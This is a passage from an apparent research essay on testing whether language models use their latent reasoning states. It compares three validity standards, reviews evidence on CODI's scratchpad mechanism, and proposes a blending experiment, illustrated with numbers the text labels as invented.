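Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, both sides agree that the third unit faithfully locates the signal. Patching its value from input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. But if the part of the patch that lies in directions with no effect on the output is removed, the output is only 1.8. The patch has lost 80% of its effect, so it counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues argue that this kind of loss is normal because hidden states naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer. They also regard a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

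I think the counterexample shows that this test can't settle the matter by itself. Checking for off-distribution states doesn't settle it either. The network only produces states of the form $(x, 0, x)$. The supposedly illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), and the supposedly faithful one gives (1, 0, 5), which is slightly farther from any natural state. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that a change of coordinates swaps the two directions in this toy network. They argue that real networks are different because their components limit which changes of coordinates make sense.

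Copying a whole hidden state from a real run avoids most of this problem because it doesn't combine parts of two states, though the copied state may still conflict with the rest of the input. So for latent thoughts, it makes sense to start with whole thoughts, and to be suspicious of any subspace that has a larger effect than the whole thought containing it.

### Three proposed standards

Aswal and colleagues ask whether a pattern in the thoughts arises specifically from the proposed mechanism, whether it holds beyond one task, model or training recipe, and whether it contributes to behavior. Their standard combines matched controls with causal tests. They describe influence on behavior as necessary for a mechanism but not sufficient, because several mechanisms could produce the same influence.

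Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, start instead from what latent reasoning is supposed to achieve. They propose four properties:

- Causality: latent thoughts can take the place of written reasoning without changing what the model predicts next.
- Minimality: a thought keeps only the information about the question that the output requires.
- Separability: thoughts differ when the outputs differ in meaning.
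- Stability: a thought doesn't depend on how the output happens to be worded, and it reflects any uncertainty between different answers.

They measure causality by how much of the written reasoning's effect the thoughts recover:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(\text{with the thoughts in place of the text})}{\text{KL}(\text{with nothing in place of the text})}.$$

Divergence here is measured from the model's predictions after the full written reasoning. If leaving out the text gives a divergence of 4 and replacing it with latent thoughts gives 1, the thoughts recover 75% of the effect.

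CODI and SIM-CoT met every requirement except minimality. CODI's thoughts recovered most of the effect of the written reasoning and did better than random vectors or thoughts from other questions, partly because CODI's training teaches the model to reproduce the effect of a written solution. SIM-CoT supervises each thought more strictly but did somewhat worse on causality, so stricter supervision doesn't guarantee a better substitute for text.

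"Causality" has an unusual meaning here, because a model can depend heavily on its latent thoughts and still fail this requirement if they don't do the same job as written reasoning. CoLaR failed it, although it depends more heavily on its thoughts than any other model Cui and colleagues tested.

No method achieved minimality. In its strictest version, this standard requires two problems with the same predicted outputs to have identical thoughts. A scratchpad shouldn't be expected to meet it, because such problems can have different intermediate results. In Carmen's puzzle problem, for example, a useful scratchpad would hold 30 and 40 as well as the answer, 70.

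Seddik and Fard prove that, for a finite set of inputs, a set of thoughts is valid by their definition exactly when it has all four properties in their strictest form. The proof doesn't carry over to their experiments, which use approximate measures. For example, they test stability by checking whether a thought indicates that the model would give more than one answer when sampled repeatedly, and they don't measure whether wording matters. Their tests of separability and stability also depend on decoding, so these tests can't show that the model uses the decoded information.

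Causal abstraction, a framework that several of Wu's coauthors helped develop, has the most specific requirement. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. For Carmen's problem, the algorithm might calculate two products and add them, with the first product stored in one particular thought. In a donor problem with 2 crosswords instead of 3, the first product is 20. If the researcher copies that thought from the donor run into Carmen's run, the model should answer $20 + 40 = 60$. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

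For Wu and colleagues, a score of 100% means the algorithm correctly describes the model's behavior under every intervention tested, and lower scores give less reason to trust it. But the score measures how well the algorithm describes the model's behavior, not how strongly the model uses a thought. At 85%, the model might follow the algorithm exactly on 85% of the problems and do something else on the rest. A high score also doesn't rule out a rival algorithm, as the XOR results show.

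| Standard | Main requirement | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls and causal tests | The pattern is absent without the mechanism, and changing the thoughts changes behavior | Researchers may misunderstand what the thoughts encode |
| Four properties | The thoughts can replace written reasoning and hold the right information | The model may not use the thoughts in the way researchers suppose |
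| Causal abstraction | Swaps change the answer as a specific algorithm predicts | Another algorithm may predict the swaps equally well |

None of the three replaces the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that, in all three cases, researchers should report which behavior they want to explain, how uncertain the result is, which null hypothesis they tested it against, and which alternative explanations remain.

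### Matching the evidence to the claim

An account such as CODI's scratchpad is easier to judge once it is split into separate claims. The last column below applies this to CODI on arithmetic, using results from earlier sections.

| Claim | Evidence required | CODI on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Decoding works better than on a suitable null | Supported, though simple hit rates are uninformative on Llama |
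| It is specific to the mechanism | Matched controls lack the pattern | Not supported, since controls show similar patterns |
| The model needs the thoughts | Accuracy falls without them, and the model doesn't just switch to another way of answering | Partly supported, since accuracy falls but the input is unfamiliar |
| The answer depends on their content | Thoughts from another problem change the answer as predicted | Well supported in some Llama and GPT-2 models |
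| The influence is localized | Changing one part has the predicted effect, and equal changes elsewhere don't | Supported within individual models |
| The finding is general | New training runs, base models and tasks give the same result | Mostly not supported |

A claim here can be true even if the one before it is false. For example, CODI's readable results aren't specific to CODI, but the answer can still depend on them.

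The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the scratchpad account, in which some CODI models store intermediate results in their thoughts and use them to answer arithmetic problems. It doesn't support the stronger claim that CODI's training method produces a scratchpad that alternates between storing numbers and calculating with them. The alternation is weaker or absent in some models, and a similar pattern appears in a model trained to reason in writing.

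The lack of replication is the most serious gap. When Ding and colleagues trained three more CODI-style models, the mechanism they had located in the first model did not have the same effect in the new ones.

A single training run can easily mislead, as work on written reasoning shows. Mendi and Bent compared two ways of rewarding their Qwen model during reinforcement learning. The resulting models scored 0.520 and 0.549 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the original model scored 0.536. Repeating the same training with different random seeds produced differences at least this large, so these scores give no basis for ranking the models.

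The choice of task can affect the result just as much. In Jia and Mu's experiments, Gemma followed an inserted error in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The kinds of inserted error differed between math and the other tasks, but further tests indicated that difficulty explained most of the variation. A researcher who used only the math problems might have concluded that the model ignores its written reasoning.

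### A blending test for graded use

None of these standards directly tests whether one thought influences one answer by degrees. I propose the following experiment, which varies whole latent thoughts in small steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did with individual neurons.

Start with a model whose answers are known to depend on the content of its thoughts, such as CODI on arithmetic. Choose pairs of problems that differ in one number and have different answers, and keep only the pairs in which the model solves both. Save the thoughts from both runs. Then run the model on the first problem again, replacing its own thought $h_t$ at every step with a blend that includes the donor's thought $d_t$:

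$$h_t(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,h_t + \lambda\, d_t.$$

An experimenter should increase $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A blend of two vectors is usually shorter than either of them (about 29% shorter at the halfway point if they have equal lengths and are at right angles), so it should be rescaled to a normal length. At each step, the experimenter should record the log-odds of both problems' answers, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability of the complete answer. Log-odds are useful here because probabilities barely move when a model is very confident, a problem that Mendi and Bent also encountered.

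A blending experiment needs two controls. The first blends in thoughts from a donor problem that has the same answer and intermediate results as the original problem. If this also changes the model's answer, the effect comes from mixing two thoughts and not from what they encode. The second adds random noise that moves each thought as far as the blend does, to measure the effect of disruption alone.

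The table shows how this might look for Carmen's problem, with invented numbers. It uses steps of a quarter to save space. The original answer is 70. In the twin, Carmen solves 2 crosswords instead of 3, so the answer is 60. The same-answer donor is a problem about 6 boxes of 5 pens and 4 boxes of 10, which also requires 30 + 40 = 70.

| What is mixed in | Log-odds of | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
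|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin's thoughts | 70 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −4 |
| Twin's thoughts | 60 | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Same-answer thoughts | 70 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Same-answer thoughts | 60 | −4 | −4 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −4 |
| Noise of the same size | 70 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Noise of the same size | 60 | −4 | −4 | −3.9 | −3.8 | −3.7 |

As the share of the twin's thoughts in the blend increases, the probability of 70 falls from 88% to 2% and the probability of 60 rises from 2% to 88%. Noise lowers the log-odds of 70 by 2, so disruption could account for up to a third of the fall in those log-odds. But noise hardly raises the log-odds of 60, so it can't explain why the model moves toward the twin's answer. Blending in same-answer thoughts has very little effect, which suggests that mixing two thoughts isn't harmful in itself.

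We classify the response by subtracting the log-odds of 60 from those of 70. Each quarter of the twin's thoughts added to the blend lowers this gap by 3, from 6 to 3, 0, −3 and −6, so on this problem the thoughts affect the answer by degrees.

If the gap were instead 6, 6, 6, −6 and −6, the thoughts would work like a switch. Dividing the largest change in any one step by the total change shows how abrupt the response is. With steps of 0.1, this ratio is about 10% if the response changes at a constant rate and 100% if it flips within one step. Intermediate values mean the response is gradual but steep in places.

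A model could respond gradually on some problems, switch abruptly on others and not respond at all on the rest. This mixture shows up only in the curves for individual problems, because switches at different points can average out to a straight line. The result should therefore be a count of the problems that show each kind of response.

If the log-odds of both answers fall, the blend is disrupting the model. If the gap moves steadily but stops at, say, 2, the thoughts have a graded influence that is too weak to override the question.

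Before the experiment, researchers should decide how steady a curve must be to count as evidence that the model uses its latent thoughts by degrees, and how far the effect must exceed that of noise. Repeating the test on several training runs would show whether the result comes from the training method or is specific to one model. Blending the latent thought at one step at a time, while letting the model recompute the later ones, would show which thoughts produce the effect.

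A dial-like curve would not show whether the model uses intermediate settings in normal runs. A blend of thoughts for 30 and 20 may not encode 25 or anything else the model ordinarily represents, and the example from Grant and colleagues shows that a halfway state can behave unlike either endpoint. One way to check is to reword Carmen's problem in many ways and find natural thoughts that lie slightly closer to or farther from the twin's. If the blending curve describes normal use, it should predict how the log-odds of 70 vary across those rewordings without any intervention.
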